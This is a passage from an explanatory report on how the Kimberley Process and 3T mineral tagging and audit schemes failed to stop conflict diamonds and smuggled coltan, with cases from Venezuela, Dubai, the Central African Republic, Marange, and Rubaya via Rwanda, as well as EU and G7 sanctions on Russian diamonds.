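A check of this kind also fails when a participant stops supplying numbers. Venezuela stopped issuing certificates in 2005, so on paper it exported no diamonds, but its diggers kept working. Their stones could reach legal buyers only with another country's certificate, and two of Venezuela's neighbours, Guyana and Brazil, mined diamonds and belonged to the scheme. A certificate from either would have given the correct exporter and weight but a false origin, as in Ghana. UN investigators examined Ghana because of an embargo, but the Security Council had not imposed one on Venezuelan diamonds.

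The participants knew about the problem. They planned a review mission to Venezuela at their November 2006 plenary, according to Rapaport's *Botswana Plenary Helps Rejuvenate KP Commitments*. The mission still had not taken place a year later, when the 2007 communiqué recorded that Venezuela had reaffirmed its commitment and invited the chair to lead a visit in early 2008. Every visit needs the host's consent, so a government could postpone scrutiny by not sending an invitation. Venezuela suspended its own trade in rough diamonds in 2008, and the participants readmitted it only in 2016.

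### Dubai and the Antwerp seizure

Belgian officials at the Diamond Office in Antwerp seized two parcels of diamonds from the United Arab Emirates in May 2014 and a third in early June. All three had arrived with Kimberley Process certificates and were addressed to Kardiam, the Belgian branch of the Central African diamond buyer Badica. The parcels weighed 3,397, 2,702 and 554 carats, according to the UN Panel of Experts.

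Every detail on the Emirati certificates may have been accurate. They gave the Emirates as the country of provenance and did not have to list where the stones were mined. But they also carried a standard statement of compliance, and if the stones were Central African, someone had broken the scheme's rules before the parcels left Dubai.

A group of experts within the Kimberley Process studied digital images of the diamonds and thought it highly probable that they came from the Central African Republic. Some resembled diamonds from Nola, in the west of the country, and others resembled those from Bria and Sam-Ouandja, in the east, where Séléka fighters controlled the mines. The experts were judging by appearance, without laboratory proof, but they still learned more about the stones' origin than anyone could have from the certificates.

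Emirati officials cooperated with the UN panel and traced the exports to 18 imported shipments. Eight came from the Democratic Republic of Congo, six from Lebanon, two from within the European Union, and one each from South Africa and Mauritius. None was recorded as coming from the Central African Republic.

The chairman of the Dubai Diamond Exchange replied publicly that Dubai had received the parcel from the Democratic Republic of Congo with a valid certificate. Congolese mining officials conceded that Central African diamonds might have entered their supply chain, but said someone could instead have smuggled the stones directly to Dubai and swapped them for inferior stones in a parcel that had arrived legally. If the total weight stayed the same, the trader's records would still balance. The panel suggested comparing photographs of the Congolese exports with photographs of the seized stones,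 which would show whether Congolese officials had certified the suspect diamonds or someone had added them later.

Kardiam denied any involvement in illicit trafficking, but the panel believed that the parcels included stones that Badica, or someone acting for it, had bought illegally. It also believed that Badica's purchases in the east had helped to finance Séléka, whose forces charged aircraft for landing near the mines. The panel found that the same two Dubai companies had sent Kardiam 19 parcels of similar size since June 2013.

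A switch like the one the Congolese officials described would raise the diamonds' value without changing their weight, so analysts would have to look for it in prices. Campaign groups have long complained that diamonds are priced much higher when they leave Dubai than when they arrive. Laundering is one possible reason, and tax is another. An African exporter with 1,000 carats worth $100 a carat could sell them to his own company in Dubai for $60 a carat, saving $9,800 at Cameroon's tax rate. The Dubai company would then export the stones at their full price. The first certificate would show $60,000 and the second $100,000, and each would match an actual invoice.

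A price gap alone doesn't show which of these things happened, or whether any of them did. Sorting stones into parcels for particular buyers legitimately raises the price. Quality also varies widely. Among the seized parcels, the 2,702-carat one had a declared value of about $33 a carat, and the 3,397-carat one about $470. If a centre imports mostly cheap stones, a few good ones can raise its average export price without any fraud. To distinguish fraud from legitimate price increases, customs officers would need to follow individual parcels through the sorting rooms, and they can't do that with the certificates.

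### Forged certificates

Forgers do not need to deceive an official at the mine or in the capital. Obale reports that in early 2016 authorities abroad intercepted forged Cameroonian certificates for 4,523 carats, though one passage mentions only a single certificate. That was more than Cameroon's reported production in any full year up to then, so an importing office that knew the statistics had reason for doubt before examining the paperwork.

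Nothing these certificates attested was true, which makes forgery the easiest of the methods to expose. The importing office's confirmation of receipt should alert the supposed exporting country, but the stones may have been sold by then. It is safer for the office to ask that country about the certificate number before admitting the parcel. Diamonds certified through the Kentzou buying houses would pass either check, because officials in Yaoundé had their certificate numbers on file.

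Digital certificates could make forgeries rarer still. The United Arab Emirates began testing a digital certification process in 2024, according to the Kimberley Process. If importers could look up every certificate in a shared database, they would immediately spot a false certificate number, but not a false origin, because the issuing government would have entered that in the database itself.

### The end of the Central African suspension

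The participants relaxed the suspension in stages. From 2016 they let the Central African Republic export diamonds from zones that met four conditions: government control, no rebel interference, safe movement and a working traceability system. At first Kimberley Process monitors had to authorise each export. In 2019, after traders complained of delays, the participants replaced this authorisation with a notice of export and checks afterwards, according to *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic* (2024), an analysis by the Belgian research institute IPIS.

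On 15 November 2024 the plenary in Dubai lifted what remained of the Central African Republic's suspension. The participants reinstated the country because it had met the minimum requirements, according to Rapaport's *Central African Republic Reinstated to KP After Decade-Long Absence*. Most of the room stood and cheered, sources told JCK for *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo on Central African Republic*. Since then the scheme has designated no diamonds as conflict diamonds.

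IPIS considers the decision largely political. It notes that the UN Security Council extended its peacekeeping mission the same week because armed groups still threatened the country. The evidence on the mines is more mixed than either account, since the UN Panel of Experts (2023) had found that armed groups still caused disturbances in the areas the government wanted to reopen, but not systematically.

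Stones from those areas no longer need a neighbour's certificate, since the Central African government can certify them itself. The change also weakens the plausibility check. Legal exports should rise as diggers and traders return to official channels, and IPIS warns that this rise could hide stones from elsewhere. Its theoretical example is Russia sending diamonds under Western sanctions to the Central African Republic for export as local production. If exports grew from 11,526 carats to 200,000, an analyst could not tell from the total alone whether smuggling had fallen or stones were being laundered on a large scale.

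Not all traders have returned to the legal route. A few weeks after the suspension ended, the authorities presented a 177-carat rough diamond, one of the largest ever found in the country. It disappeared in January 2025. *Captured Riches* (Behalal, De Koning and Dukhan, 2025) reports that a licensed South African trader had agreed to buy it for $5 million. According to the report's sources, the deal collapsed after the local head of the Wagner Group, a Russian military company, intervened, and there is no record of a legal export.

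## Why has the Kimberley Process not closed its gaps?

The participants have known about most of these gaps for years. UN experts, campaign groups and the scheme's own review teams have described them in detail, and some remedies are simple to write into the rules, such as listing every country of origin on the certificate of a mixed parcel. But every participant must agree to a rule change, including any government that benefits from the gap.

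### One objection is enough

Under consensus, a government doesn't need allies to block a proposal, as it would under majority voting. It only has to object, and it need not offer an alternative, because the old rule stays in force. An accused country or its ally can therefore block a new restriction on that country's exports. But once a restriction is in place, its supporters can keep it there by refusing to lift it.

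Participants also use their vetoes in quarrels that have little to do with diamonds. In 2025 Israel blocked Qatar's bid to chair the scheme in 2026, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With “Everybody Frustrated”* (2025). The United Arab Emirates then offered to stay on as chair, but South Africa objected that the position should rotate. The November plenary in Dubai ended without a chair for the following year.

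India, which eventually took the post, defends consensus. At an informal meeting of the UN Security Council in November 2026, its ambassador argued that resource governance works best when it is "voluntary, consensus-based, and nationally led", according to News India Times' *India champions Diamond Trade and fairer rules at UN* (2026). This view has merit because each government's own officials have to enforce the rules, and an outvoted government can enforce them badly or leave. Departures would also weaken the threat of exclusion, which rests on the participants' 99.8 per cent share of world production. Majority voting could also let importing countries impose costs that only the producers would bear.

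The Kimberley Process can act against a member only if no other member is prepared to defend it. No member stopped the chair from removing the Republic of Congo in 2004, but other members defended Zimbabwe, and it was not removed.

### Marange

In 2006 diggers found diamonds at Marange, in eastern Zimbabwe, and tens of thousands of people came to look for more. In late October 2008 the government sent the army to clear the fields, and soldiers fired on the diggers from helicopters and from the ground. Human Rights Watch later reported that more than 200 people had been killed and that soldiers had forced villagers, including children, to dig diamonds for them. The government denied the killings.

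The stones still did not count as conflict diamonds, because the soldiers served a recognised government and the definition covers only rebels and their allies. Participants who wanted to act therefore had to base their case on Zimbabwe's internal controls. A review mission visited Zimbabwe in mid-2009, found smuggling and military involvement in the mining, and recommended a suspension of at least six months.

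The plenary in Swakopmund, Namibia, that November did not suspend Zimbabwe. Its southern African neighbours opposed suspension, and the participants settled on a work plan that Zimbabwe accepted. Zimbabwe could export Marange diamonds only after a monitor had approved the shipment, while its other mines exported as before. The monitor was Abbey Chikane, who had led the mission to the Republic of Congo.

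In June 2010 Chikane concluded that Zimbabwe met the minimum requirements. Western governments and campaign groups disagreed, partly because the police had just arrested Farai Maguwu, a Zimbabwean activist who had documented abuses at Marange and met Chikane. A compromise in July allowed two supervised exports, but the talks then stalled again. In June 2011 the chair, who came from the Democratic Republic of Congo, announced that exports could resume. The United States, the European Union and Canada said there was no consensus for this, and the campaign groups walked out of the meeting. In November 2011 a plenary in Kinshasa agreed to let mining companies at Marange export under continued monitoring if they met the scheme's requirements.

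Global Witness left the Kimberley Process the following month. The group had helped expose the trade in conflict diamonds in the 1990s and had campaigned for the scheme. It now argued that the participants had failed over Côte d'Ivoire, Venezuela and Zimbabwe, and that buyers still couldn't tell whether their diamonds paid for violence. Other campaign groups stayed, since members of the scheme can join review visits and read the confidential reports. Partnership Africa Canada stayed until 2017, when it changed its name to IMPACT and left.

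For two years, the restrictions held back much of the legal trade in Marange diamonds and brought a monitor to the fields. But the participants were judging fences, records and smuggling, and a mine can pass on all three while the men who control it beat the diggers. In Ghana and Cameroon, buyers received certificates with a false country of origin. By contrast, a certificate for Marange diamonds in 2012 could have been entirely accurate, so better record-keeping would not have helped.

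### Whose violence counts?

Campaigners and the diamond industry have tried several times to widen the definition of a conflict diamond. A three-year reform cycle ended in New Delhi in 2019. According to IDEX Online, the industry's representative called a new definition tantalisingly close. But Shamiso Mtisi, who coordinated the campaign groups in the scheme, said in IPIS's *Conflict diamond certification scheme unable and unwilling to reform* (2019) that the 82 states could only agree "that, in fact, they do not agree on anything substantial". The states also declined to commit to a permanent secretariat.

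Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made agreement harder, because some governments now wanted the scheme to deal with one participant's war against another. At that year's plenary in Gaborone, Edward Asscher, then president of the World Diamond Council, told delegates that failure was "not an option", but they did not reach agreement.

The 2025 attempt got further. In May the African Diamond Producers Association proposed new wording, and the industry backed it. The text that reached the Dubai plenary covered violence by militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private military companies and "other non-state actors", according to *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamond reform* (2025). It also added armed conflict and systematic or widespread violence to the acts covered, and brought mining communities within the scheme's mandate. (Jewellery Monthly's *Kimberley Process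 Urged to Adopt Expanded Definition of Conflict Diamonds* (2025) described a draft that included violence by states as well, but the disagreement in Dubai makes sense only if the final text left it out.)

The European Union, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine rejected the proposed expansion of the conflict-diamond definition because it did not cover state actors. Their opposition was enough to block it because the rules require all members to approve such a change, according to Rapaport's *Kimberley Process Fails to Expand Conflict-Diamond Definition* (2025).

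The opponents of the new definition have a stronger case than the accusation of playing politics suggests. The definition would not have covered the killings at Marange, the worst episode in the scheme's history, because soldiers carried them out. It would also have left Russian diamonds with valid certificates. EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2025), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, puts Russia's share of world diamond production at around a third and expresses regret that the scheme "was prevented from discussing" how those stones pay for the war. Voting for the new definition would have meant telling consumers that the certificate now dealt with violence, while it still covered diamonds that finance an invasion. Hans Merket, a researcher at IPIS, told JCK that the EU would never have accepted this and that everyone had known that from the outset.

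African producers answered that the text dealt with the violence their communities actually face. Ellah Muchemwa, the association's director, pointed out that there are far fewer rebel movements than when the scheme began, so the old definition protects hardly anyone. Her members were willing to let outsiders look at militias and mercenaries on their territory. But a clause on state actors would let foreign governments judge how an African army or police force behaves and then stop a country's main export. Diamonds pay for schools and clinics in countries such as Botswana, and producers were already losing revenue in a weak market. Ahmed bin Sulayem, the Emirati chair, said that 30 countries had endorsed the text, including every African one present, and asked why Africa should wait while others settled their ideological differences. That is only about half of the scheme's 60 participants,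 though at least one of them, the United States, did not attend.

The industry saw the choice as one between some improvement and none. Feriel Zerouki, then the World Diamond Council's president, said that treaties never use the term "state actors" and that the UN speaks of non-state armed groups, so customs officials and traders would have had an established category to work with. She accused those who demanded more of setting impossible requirements to make the reform fail. Blocking the text protected neither the victims of soldiers nor the victims of militias.

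Civil society groups refused to put some victims ahead of others. Jaff Bamenjo, who coordinates the campaign groups still in the scheme, told JCK that leaving out government abuses would lower standards, and that all perpetrators should answer for their violence. He said Ukraine was defending its sovereignty just as the African states were defending theirs. His coalition would not blame only the Western governments, because every proposal had drawn a veto from someone, and it called for the scheme to rethink how it makes decisions.

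The narrower text would probably have done some good, because it could have applied to private forces such as the Wagner Group in the Central African Republic, although Wagner's ties to the Russian state show how hard it is to separate a company from a government. But defining which stones officials should refuse doesn't help them recognise those stones.

Zerouki expected no new attempt before the next reform cycle in 2028, but her successor, Ronnie VanderLinden, asked for a decision when the plenary opened in New Delhi on 30 November 2026. More than 300 delegates from 49 countries and the EU attended, according to ANI's *India Strengthens Global Trade While Hosting Kimberley Process Event* (2026). India hoped for at least an agreed communiqué. No report of the outcome was available on 4 December, the plenary's last scheduled day.

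### How the G7 and EU excluded Russian diamonds

Russia belongs to the Kimberley Process and can veto any measure against itself. The Group of Seven, a forum of large Western economies and Japan, therefore acted outside it, as diamond buyers. In December 2023 its leaders agreed to ban imports of Russian diamonds, a trade worth about €4 billion a year to Russia, according to the European Commission's *Restrictions on Diamonds* (2025). The Commission argues that such a ban works only if the countries that make up a major part of the world's retail market join in.

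The EU introduced its part of the ban in stages:

| From | EU rule |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2024 | No diamonds that come from Russia or pass through it |
| 1 March 2024 | No Russian stones of 1 carat or more, even if a third country has processed them |
| 1 September 2024 | The threshold falls to 0.5 carats |
| 1 March 2025 | Kimberley Process certificates for mixed parcels of rough must name every country of mining origin |
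| 24 April 2026 | Importers of polished stones cut in third countries must provide evidence of traceability |

Importers must send rough stones of half a carat or more to the Diamond Office in Antwerp, which already handled 99.99 per cent of the EU's rough imports. Officials there inspect the stones and check the Kimberley Process certificate and supporting papers, such as invoices and transport documents. If satisfied, they issue a "G7 certificate", a 35-digit number that goes on the import declaration. Other G7 members accept the certificate as evidence that the stones are not Russian.

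The rule on mixed parcels closed one of the scheme's old gaps without needing the other participants' agreement. An exporter who wants to sell in Antwerp can no longer use a certificate that does not state where the stones were mined, unless the stones already have a G7 certificate or are exempt as old stock. However, a list of countries does not show which stone came from which country. The main evidence is still a certificate from another government, so if a producing country had certified Russian stones as its own, only the physical inspection might expose them.

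Polished stones have no Kimberley Process certificate, so importers sign a declaration that the diamonds were not mined or processed in Russia and that the importers have taken "reasonable steps" to verify this. Ine Tassignon, spokesperson for the Antwerp World Diamond Centre (AWDC), the local trade body, told JCK (2025) that importers must be able to prove they asked their supplier, for instance by keeping the email, and should expect spot checks. AWDC's *Quick step-by-step plan* describes this to companies as an obligation of effort, not of result. The declaration resembles the industry's older invoice warranties but is backed by sanctions law.

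In its guidance, the Commission asked for the declaration from 1 January 2026. The EU's twentieth sanctions package then extended the legal duty to polished stones from 24 April, according to the law firm Roschier's summary, *EU adopts 20th Russia sanctions package*. Another law firm, Steptoe, describes such declarations as one form of the required evidence.

Some Russian diamonds can still enter the EU legally. The EU applies its weight threshold to the stone as it arrives, so if a workshop in a third country cuts a 0.9-carat Russian rough stone into a 0.4-carat gem, the ban doesn't cover the gem. The EU also postponed its ban on jewellery made in third countries with Russian stones, and by December 2025 it had set no new date.

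Stones that left Russia before the cut-off dates are exempt too. The United States has a similar exemption and in August 2026 extended it to September 2027, according to IDEX Online's *US Extends Russian Diamond Import Waiver to 2027*. Such exemptions are fair to traders who bought stones lawfully, but they also let a smuggler backdate the purchase instead of hiding the stone's Russian origin.

### Tracing single stones

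The G7's original design, which the European Commission (2023) published, was more ambitious than declarations. Producers would register each rough diamond on a traceability platform in the country where they mined it. Officials at the import office would physically check the stone, query the platform through a shared blockchain ledger, and add a certificate to the ledger. The certificate number would stay with the goods, linking a polished stone to the rough stone it came from.

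That link would let tracing continue past the cutting workshop, where the Kimberley Process stops. Suppose a workshop cuts a registered 3-carat stone into gems of 1 carat and 0.5 carats and records both under the parent stone's number. If someone later adds another 1-carat gem under the same number, the total rises to 2.5 carats. Cutters often lose around half of a stone, so an inspector would have reason to ask questions. A scan of each stone could also expose a swap like the one the Congolese officials suggested in the Dubai case.

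The EU never made this system compulsory. It was due to be fully operational on 1 September 2024, but the EU postponed the deadline to March 2025 and then, in a second postponement (National Jeweler, 2025), to January 2026. Industry leaders had complained that the rules were unclear and said companies were not ready, according to Rapaport's *EU Delays Traceability Rules, Requires Specific Mining Origin on Certs* (2025). In December 2025, two weeks before the January deadline, the Commission announced that it would keep accepting ordinary documents because countries still differed in the evidence they required. Tassignon said traders were relieved. The larger companies had advanced systems, but some smaller ones had not started.

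Some companies trace individual stones voluntarily. De Beers, one of the largest diamond producers, built a blockchain platform called Tracr that gives each diamond an identity when it is mined. But in March 2025 no single platform was ready for the whole industry, according to Securing Industry. De Beers has an easier task than most because its stones come from large mines where it controls the first entry. About 1.5 million people dig for diamonds by hand or with simple tools. Someone at a buying house would have to make the first entry for their stones, and could register a smuggled stone as local.

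There is little evidence that tracing individual stones has worked better than the Kimberley certificate. Tracing is better designed to detect swaps and follow stones through cutting. But there seem to be no published figures on how many Russian or smuggled stones it has stopped, and a voluntary platform can't stop stones that nobody registers.

The Kimberley Process itself is moving more slowly. At the New Delhi plenary, the United Arab Emirates presented its first live digital certificate, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تُطلق أول شهادة ذكية للماس الخام* (2026). The certificate covers a whole shipment and accompanies the compulsory paper version. Officials can scan a code to confirm who issued it and when. A cross-border trial is due in 2027. The developers hope to eventually link such certificates to independently verified data on origin. But India's commerce secretary told the plenary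 that digital certificates and traceability should be "voluntary, phased and affordable", IANS reported.

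## How are conflict minerals tagged and audited, and how did smuggled ore pass?

Any member government of the Kimberley Process can veto a new rule. The rules on 3T minerals (the ores of tin, tantalum and tungsten) mostly bind the companies that buy them, so mining countries have no such veto. American and European legislators decided what manufacturers and importers had to find out about their suppliers. Companies passed these demands along the supply chain, and industry bodies set up tagging and audit schemes to meet them.

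### Laws for the buyers

The common standard is the OECD's due diligence guidance, which governments, companies and campaign groups developed in 2010. Under the guidance, companies that buy minerals from conflict areas should take five steps: set up systems for knowing their suppliers, identify risks, respond to them, have independent auditors examine smelters and refiners, and report every year. A buyer should immediately stop buying from a supplier if there is a reasonable risk that the supplier is connected to an armed group. It may keep buying while a supplier corrects lesser problems.

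The guidance is voluntary, but lawmakers have built on it. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which the US Congress passed in July 2010, covers companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator. They must ask whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) or a neighbouring country. If the minerals may have come from there, the companies must investigate further and publish a report. The law does not forbid them to use conflict minerals. In 2017 the SEC's staff weakened the law by announcing that they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that made only the initial inquiry.

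Since January 2021, the EU's 2017 regulation has required companies that import ores and metals above set yearly amounts to follow the OECD's steps. It does not cover imports of finished phones.

The International Conference on the Great Lakes Region, an organisation of twelve African states that includes the DRC and Rwanda, asks its members to inspect their mines and issue a certificate for each shipment of 3T minerals they export. This part of the system most resembles the Kimberley Process, since each government vouches for its own exports.

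### One bag of coltan

Suppose a digger in Rwanda fills a 50-kilogram bag with coltan. Rwandan law requires someone to trace the ore before export, and for most of the past fifteen years this has meant ITSCI, which the tin industry's association founded in 2009. An official of the Rwanda Mines, Petroleum and Gas Board weighs the bag, closes it with a numbered tag and writes the number, weight and mine in a logbook. The tag is supposed to mean that nobody smuggled the ore in from the DRC. (In the DRC itself, it means that the ore comes from a mine the government has approved as free of armed groups and child labour.)

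A trader takes the bag to an exporter in the capital, Kigali. The exporter opens it and mixes the ore with ore from other tagged bags until there is enough for a shipment. A laboratory measures how much tantalum the ore contains, and the government issues the regional certificate. A trading company, often in the United Arab Emirates or Hong Kong, buys the shipment and sends it from the port of Dar es Salaam or Mombasa to a smelter.

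The smelter uses heat and acid to extract the tantalum, and after that nobody can trace the metal to a particular bag. Auditors visit the smelter under the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process (RMAP), a programme of the Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), an industry body whose members are mainly manufacturers. A capacitor maker buys the tantalum, and a phone company that uses the capacitors may name the smelter in its annual report to the SEC.

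Regulators and industry chose smelters as the control point because there are few of them and they are the last place where ore can be matched to its papers. Global Witness's *Who buys Rwanda’s smuggled coltan?* (2026) identifies eight smelters that processed most of Rwanda's coltan between January 2023 and September 2025. Six are in China, one in Kazakhstan and one in Thailand.

There are about as few exporters, since seven companies sold almost 85 per cent of Rwanda's coltan in the same period. But an exporter needs little more than an office, a warehouse and a licence, and its owners can start again under another name. A smelter is a large factory that its owners cannot easily replace, so they have more to lose if customers reject it.

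The phone company relies on the smelter's audit, the auditor relies largely on the smelter's papers, and those papers trace back to the official who handles the tags.

### Coltan from Rubaya

The mines at Rubaya, a town in North Kivu province in the eastern DRC, supply around 15 per cent of the world's tantalum. In late 2023 M23, a rebel movement that fights alongside Rwandan troops, seized the main roads around the town, and by April 2024 it held the mines. ITSCI had suspended tagging in the area in December 2023, so the coltan had no legal way out of the DRC. Like Central African diamonds after the 2013 suspension, it was smuggled into a neighbouring country that could still supply papers.

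UN experts estimated that smugglers took more than 120 tonnes of coltan a month to Rwanda between May and October 2024, and that M23 earned $800,000 a month by taxing its production and trade, according to Global Witness. One source told the group that traders paid $4 a kilogram to M23 and $3 to the Rwandan government, and had to show the receipt at roadblocks and at the border. M23 was in effect running its own chain of custody, which it had a strong financial reason to enforce. On 120 tonnes, $4 a kilogram comes to $480,000 a month, so taxes on the diggers or a larger tonnage would have to account for the rest of the UN figure.

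The smuggling probably grew after M23 captured Goma, a city on the Rwandan border, in January 2025. The UN Group of Experts on the DRC described one week in late March 2025 when nine trucks and three smaller vehicles took Rubaya minerals across the border there. The experts assumed 20 tonnes for each truck and 5 for each smaller vehicle:

9 × 20 + 3 × 5 = 195 tonnes

That is more than six weeks of smuggling at the 2024 rate. But the figure assumes every vehicle carried its full load, and one week may not be typical.

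The UN Group of Experts works mainly from testimony, which it checks against other witnesses, photographs, documents and satellite images. M23 has barred the Group from Goma since January 2025. In a later report, the Group said the ban had probably led it to under-report abuses. It also found that M23 had extended its control to areas producing about half of the tin ore and coltan in neighbouring South Kivu.

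Rwanda denies that it exploits the DRC's minerals, according to infonews.ca's *UN experts say Rwanda supported rebels in Congo and smuggled minerals*.

### What the trade figures show

Rwanda's official coltan exports rose from 1,046 tonnes in 2021 to 2,743 tonnes in 2025. The table compares the official figures, in tonnes, with the exports ITSCI tagged and the imports from Rwanda that other countries recorded. Global Witness took the official figures from Rwanda's central bank, and ITSCI (2026) gave the 2025 figures for tagged exports and imports in its reply to Global Witness.

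| Year | Official exports | Tagged by ITSCI | Other countries' imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,070 | 2,021 | – |
| 2024 | 2,384 | 2,354 | over 2,900 |
| 2025 | 2,743 | 2,038 | 3,264 |

Rwanda's official coltan exports grew most in 2023, by 766 tonnes, before M23 took over the mines at Rubaya. Armed groups were already raiding Rubaya that year, and Global Witness argues that smuggling was high before the takeover. ITSCI responds that Rwanda has its own coltan mines, that companies have invested in them, and that it is wrong to attribute every increase to smuggling. Export totals alone can't show how much of the growth came from smuggling and how much from Rwandan mines.

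Rwanda's total exports of 3T minerals are harder to explain. The Rwanda Development Board declared annual production of 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes to show that the exports could have been mined in Rwanda. The UN Group of Experts found that Rwanda's own statistics institute, independent geological studies and ITSCI's records contradicted this claim. Even if the claim were true, production would fall short of official exports, which were 13,295 tonnes in 2025 according to an ITSCI (2026) statement on trade data. The increase reported in that statement implies exports of 9,987 tonnes in 2024. Stocks or legal imports could account for part of the gap, and production may have grown since the board made its claim, but Rwanda does not publish the output figures for individual mines needed to check this.

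ITSCI disputes the UN's estimate that 120 tonnes were smuggled each month. It told Global Witness that tagged tantalum exports rose by only about 300 tonnes in 2024. Eight months of smuggling at the UN's rate would total 960 tonnes. If all of it had been tagged and added to the previous year's trade, the increase should have been about three times as large.

This objection would be strong if the ore tagged in 2023 had all come from Rwandan mines. If much of it was already smuggled, coltan from M23's mines could have taken its place without raising the total. Some of the coltan may also have left Rwanda without tags. In 2024, other countries recorded importing over 500 tonnes more from Rwanda than Rwanda recorded exporting. China's imports alone rose by 715 tonnes, though part of that increase may be ore that would previously have gone to smelters elsewhere. International trade statistics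 also contain errors and omissions.

ITSCI has figures on each mine's production and each supplier's sales, and these could help settle the argument. It refused to give them to Global Witness, citing commercial confidentiality.

### How tags reached smuggled bags

Four traders who sold Rubaya coltan to ITSCI members told Global Witness that the bags received ITSCI tags. One said the exporting company in Kigali attached them itself. Another said he could call the Rwandan mining authorities and they would bring as many tags as he needed. A third collected his tags at Kibumba, a Congolese border town, so his ore had Rwandan papers for the drive to Kigali. Rwanda's mining board did not answer the group's questions.

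In these methods, someone recorded a false mine of origin for genuine tags, just as someone used a false purchase receipt to pass off Central African diamonds as Cameroonian.

ITSCI replies that officials cannot get unlimited tags, because it distributes them every two weeks according to what each mine could plausibly produce. It adds that tags from other schemes may be available without limit. Rationing tags is sensible because it limits how much ore can be laundered through each mine, but the limit is only as accurate as the production estimate. If a mine yields 1 tonne in two weeks and ITSCI believes it can yield 10, the operator has spare tags for 9 tonnes of ore from elsewhere.

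There is evidence that some mine production estimates in the DRC were inflated. Global Witness' *The ITSCI Laundromat* (2022) draws on visits to more than ten mining areas and interviews with over 90 people. At some mines near Rubaya, ITSCI's production estimates were ten times those from a UN source. Around Nzibira, in South Kivu, officials tagged nearly 83 tonnes of 3T minerals in the first three months of 2021, but the approved mines there had produced less than a fifth of that amount. A trader elsewhere admitted naming a mine that everyone knew had been idle for a year. ITSCI said it had no reason to think its estimates were inaccurate, and the tin association and its local partner disputed the figures for Nzibira.

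ITSCI's staff notice suspicious cases and publish summaries of them. For example, they reported implausible quantities in a depot belonging to a supplier of Kanzamin, a large exporter. ITSCI says it recorded 184 incidents in 2025 involving plausibility or misused tags, 44 of them high-risk (Global Witness, citing an earlier reply from ITSCI, gives 70). ITSCI warns its members through incident reports, but a report doesn't by itself stop the exporter from shipping.

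Global Witness concluded that at least five of Rwanda's seven largest exporters had bought coltan from Rubaya. One was Boss Mining Solution, which the UN Group of Experts also named as a buyer. Its head, Eddy Habimana, told Reuters that the company had "never been involved in purchasing coltan from Rubaya", according to *Major Rwandan coltan exporter bought smuggled Congolese minerals, UN report says*. ITSCI had published reports of incidents involving Boss Mining but had not suspended it.

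For its 2026 report, Global Witness interviewed more than 70 people and compared customs data from several sources. Its main evidence against the exporters comes from anonymous traders, who described their own illegal sales and had no obvious reason to invent them. In two cases, a researcher posed as a trader from Rubaya, and the exporter offered to buy the coltan and help with the border crossing. These offers show a willingness to buy smuggled ore but don't prove that a purchase took place. ITSCI objects that Global Witness did not link any particular shipment to conflict financing and relied heavily on old allegations. The objection is fair about individual shipments, but outsiders could hardly identify one without the records that ITSCI and the exporters keep private.

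M23 also stole ore that already had tags. From January 2025 its fighters took more than 500 tonnes of tagged and untagged 3T minerals from exporters' warehouses in Goma and Bukavu, the capital of South Kivu, according to the UN Group of Experts. Videos showed them tearing off the tags. ITSCI cancelled the tags and logbooks at once so that nobody could use those numbers again. The ore went to Rwanda, where traders mixed it with local production. Cancelling a tag is useful only if the next buyer refuses ore without a valid one, and new tags were available in Rwanda.

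### What the smelter auditors checked

All eight smelters that Global Witness identified passed RMAP assessments in 2024 and 2025. Seven of the assessments covered at least part of the period when M23 held Rubaya.

An RMAP auditor examines how a smelter checks its suppliers. A smelter that buys from high-risk sources must assess whether the mines named in its paperwork could have produced the ore, and the auditor reviews that assessment along with the commercial links between mine and smelter. The auditor doesn't test the ore. RMI's standard states that the process does not certify material or determine that it is conflict-free.

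Even the plausibility check has a serious weakness, because a smelter and its auditor usually don't know how much other smelters buy from the same mine. Suppose a mine can produce 10 tonnes a month, and the paperwork for one month shows it selling 8 tonnes to each of four smelters. Each auditor compares 8 tonnes with 10 and finds nothing wrong, but the four smelters together have bought 32 tonnes, at least 22 of which came from somewhere else. Detecting this requires purchase records from all four smelters.

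Auditors may also have missed warning signs in individual files. The audit reports on two Chinese smelters, Jiujiang Jinxin and Ximei Resources, indicated that neither bought from high-risk areas. Global Witness has trade data suggesting that both bought Rwandan coltan during the same period.

RMI rejects as unfounded the claim that its audits can't ensure smelters are conflict-free. It points out that months can pass between mining and smelting, and says at least one shipment spent over a year in a warehouse before reaching the smelter. Auditors might therefore not review some ore exported in 2024 and 2025 until 2026, which could explain individual mismatches between customs data and audit reports. RMI declined to identify the shipment, citing confidentiality, so outsiders can't check how many mismatches such delays explain.

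Global Witness believes that at least four of the eight smelters probably processed conflict coltan. Three of them, all Chinese, denied it and cited their due diligence. The fourth, Ulba in Kazakhstan, confirmed buying from a Hong Kong trader that the United States later sanctioned, but denied that the ore was connected to conflict. Ulba said it had stopped buying from the region in May 2024.

Manufacturers often treat an audit as proof of more than RMI promises. Samsung told Global Witness that it had no concerns about one of the Chinese smelters and cited the smelter's RMI audit. Ericsson replied that the smelters were RMI-conformant but promised to review the cases. Nvidia, which also lists smelters that Global Witness links to Rubaya, did not reply. In 2025 the EU recognised RMAP under its own regulation, so importers can cite the audits as evidence that they have met their legal duties.

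Apple told its suppliers that their smelters must stop buying 3T minerals and gold from the DRC and Rwanda, because it feared that industry certification could no longer work. Global Witness asked how Apple could be sure they had stopped, since smelters usually mix ores from different countries, but received no answer. ITSCI opposes such boycotts because they also punish honest miners, and instead suspends areas under armed control.

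### A test of the ore itself

Germany's geological survey developed a way to check origin without relying on tags, called the "analytical fingerprint". A laboratory measures the minerals and trace elements in an ore sample and, for coltan, the geological age of the grains. It compares the results with reference samples from the mine named in the papers. If they differ too much, the ore did not all come from that mine. The method requires honestly collected reference samples, and a shipment blended from many mines is harder to judge than a single bag.

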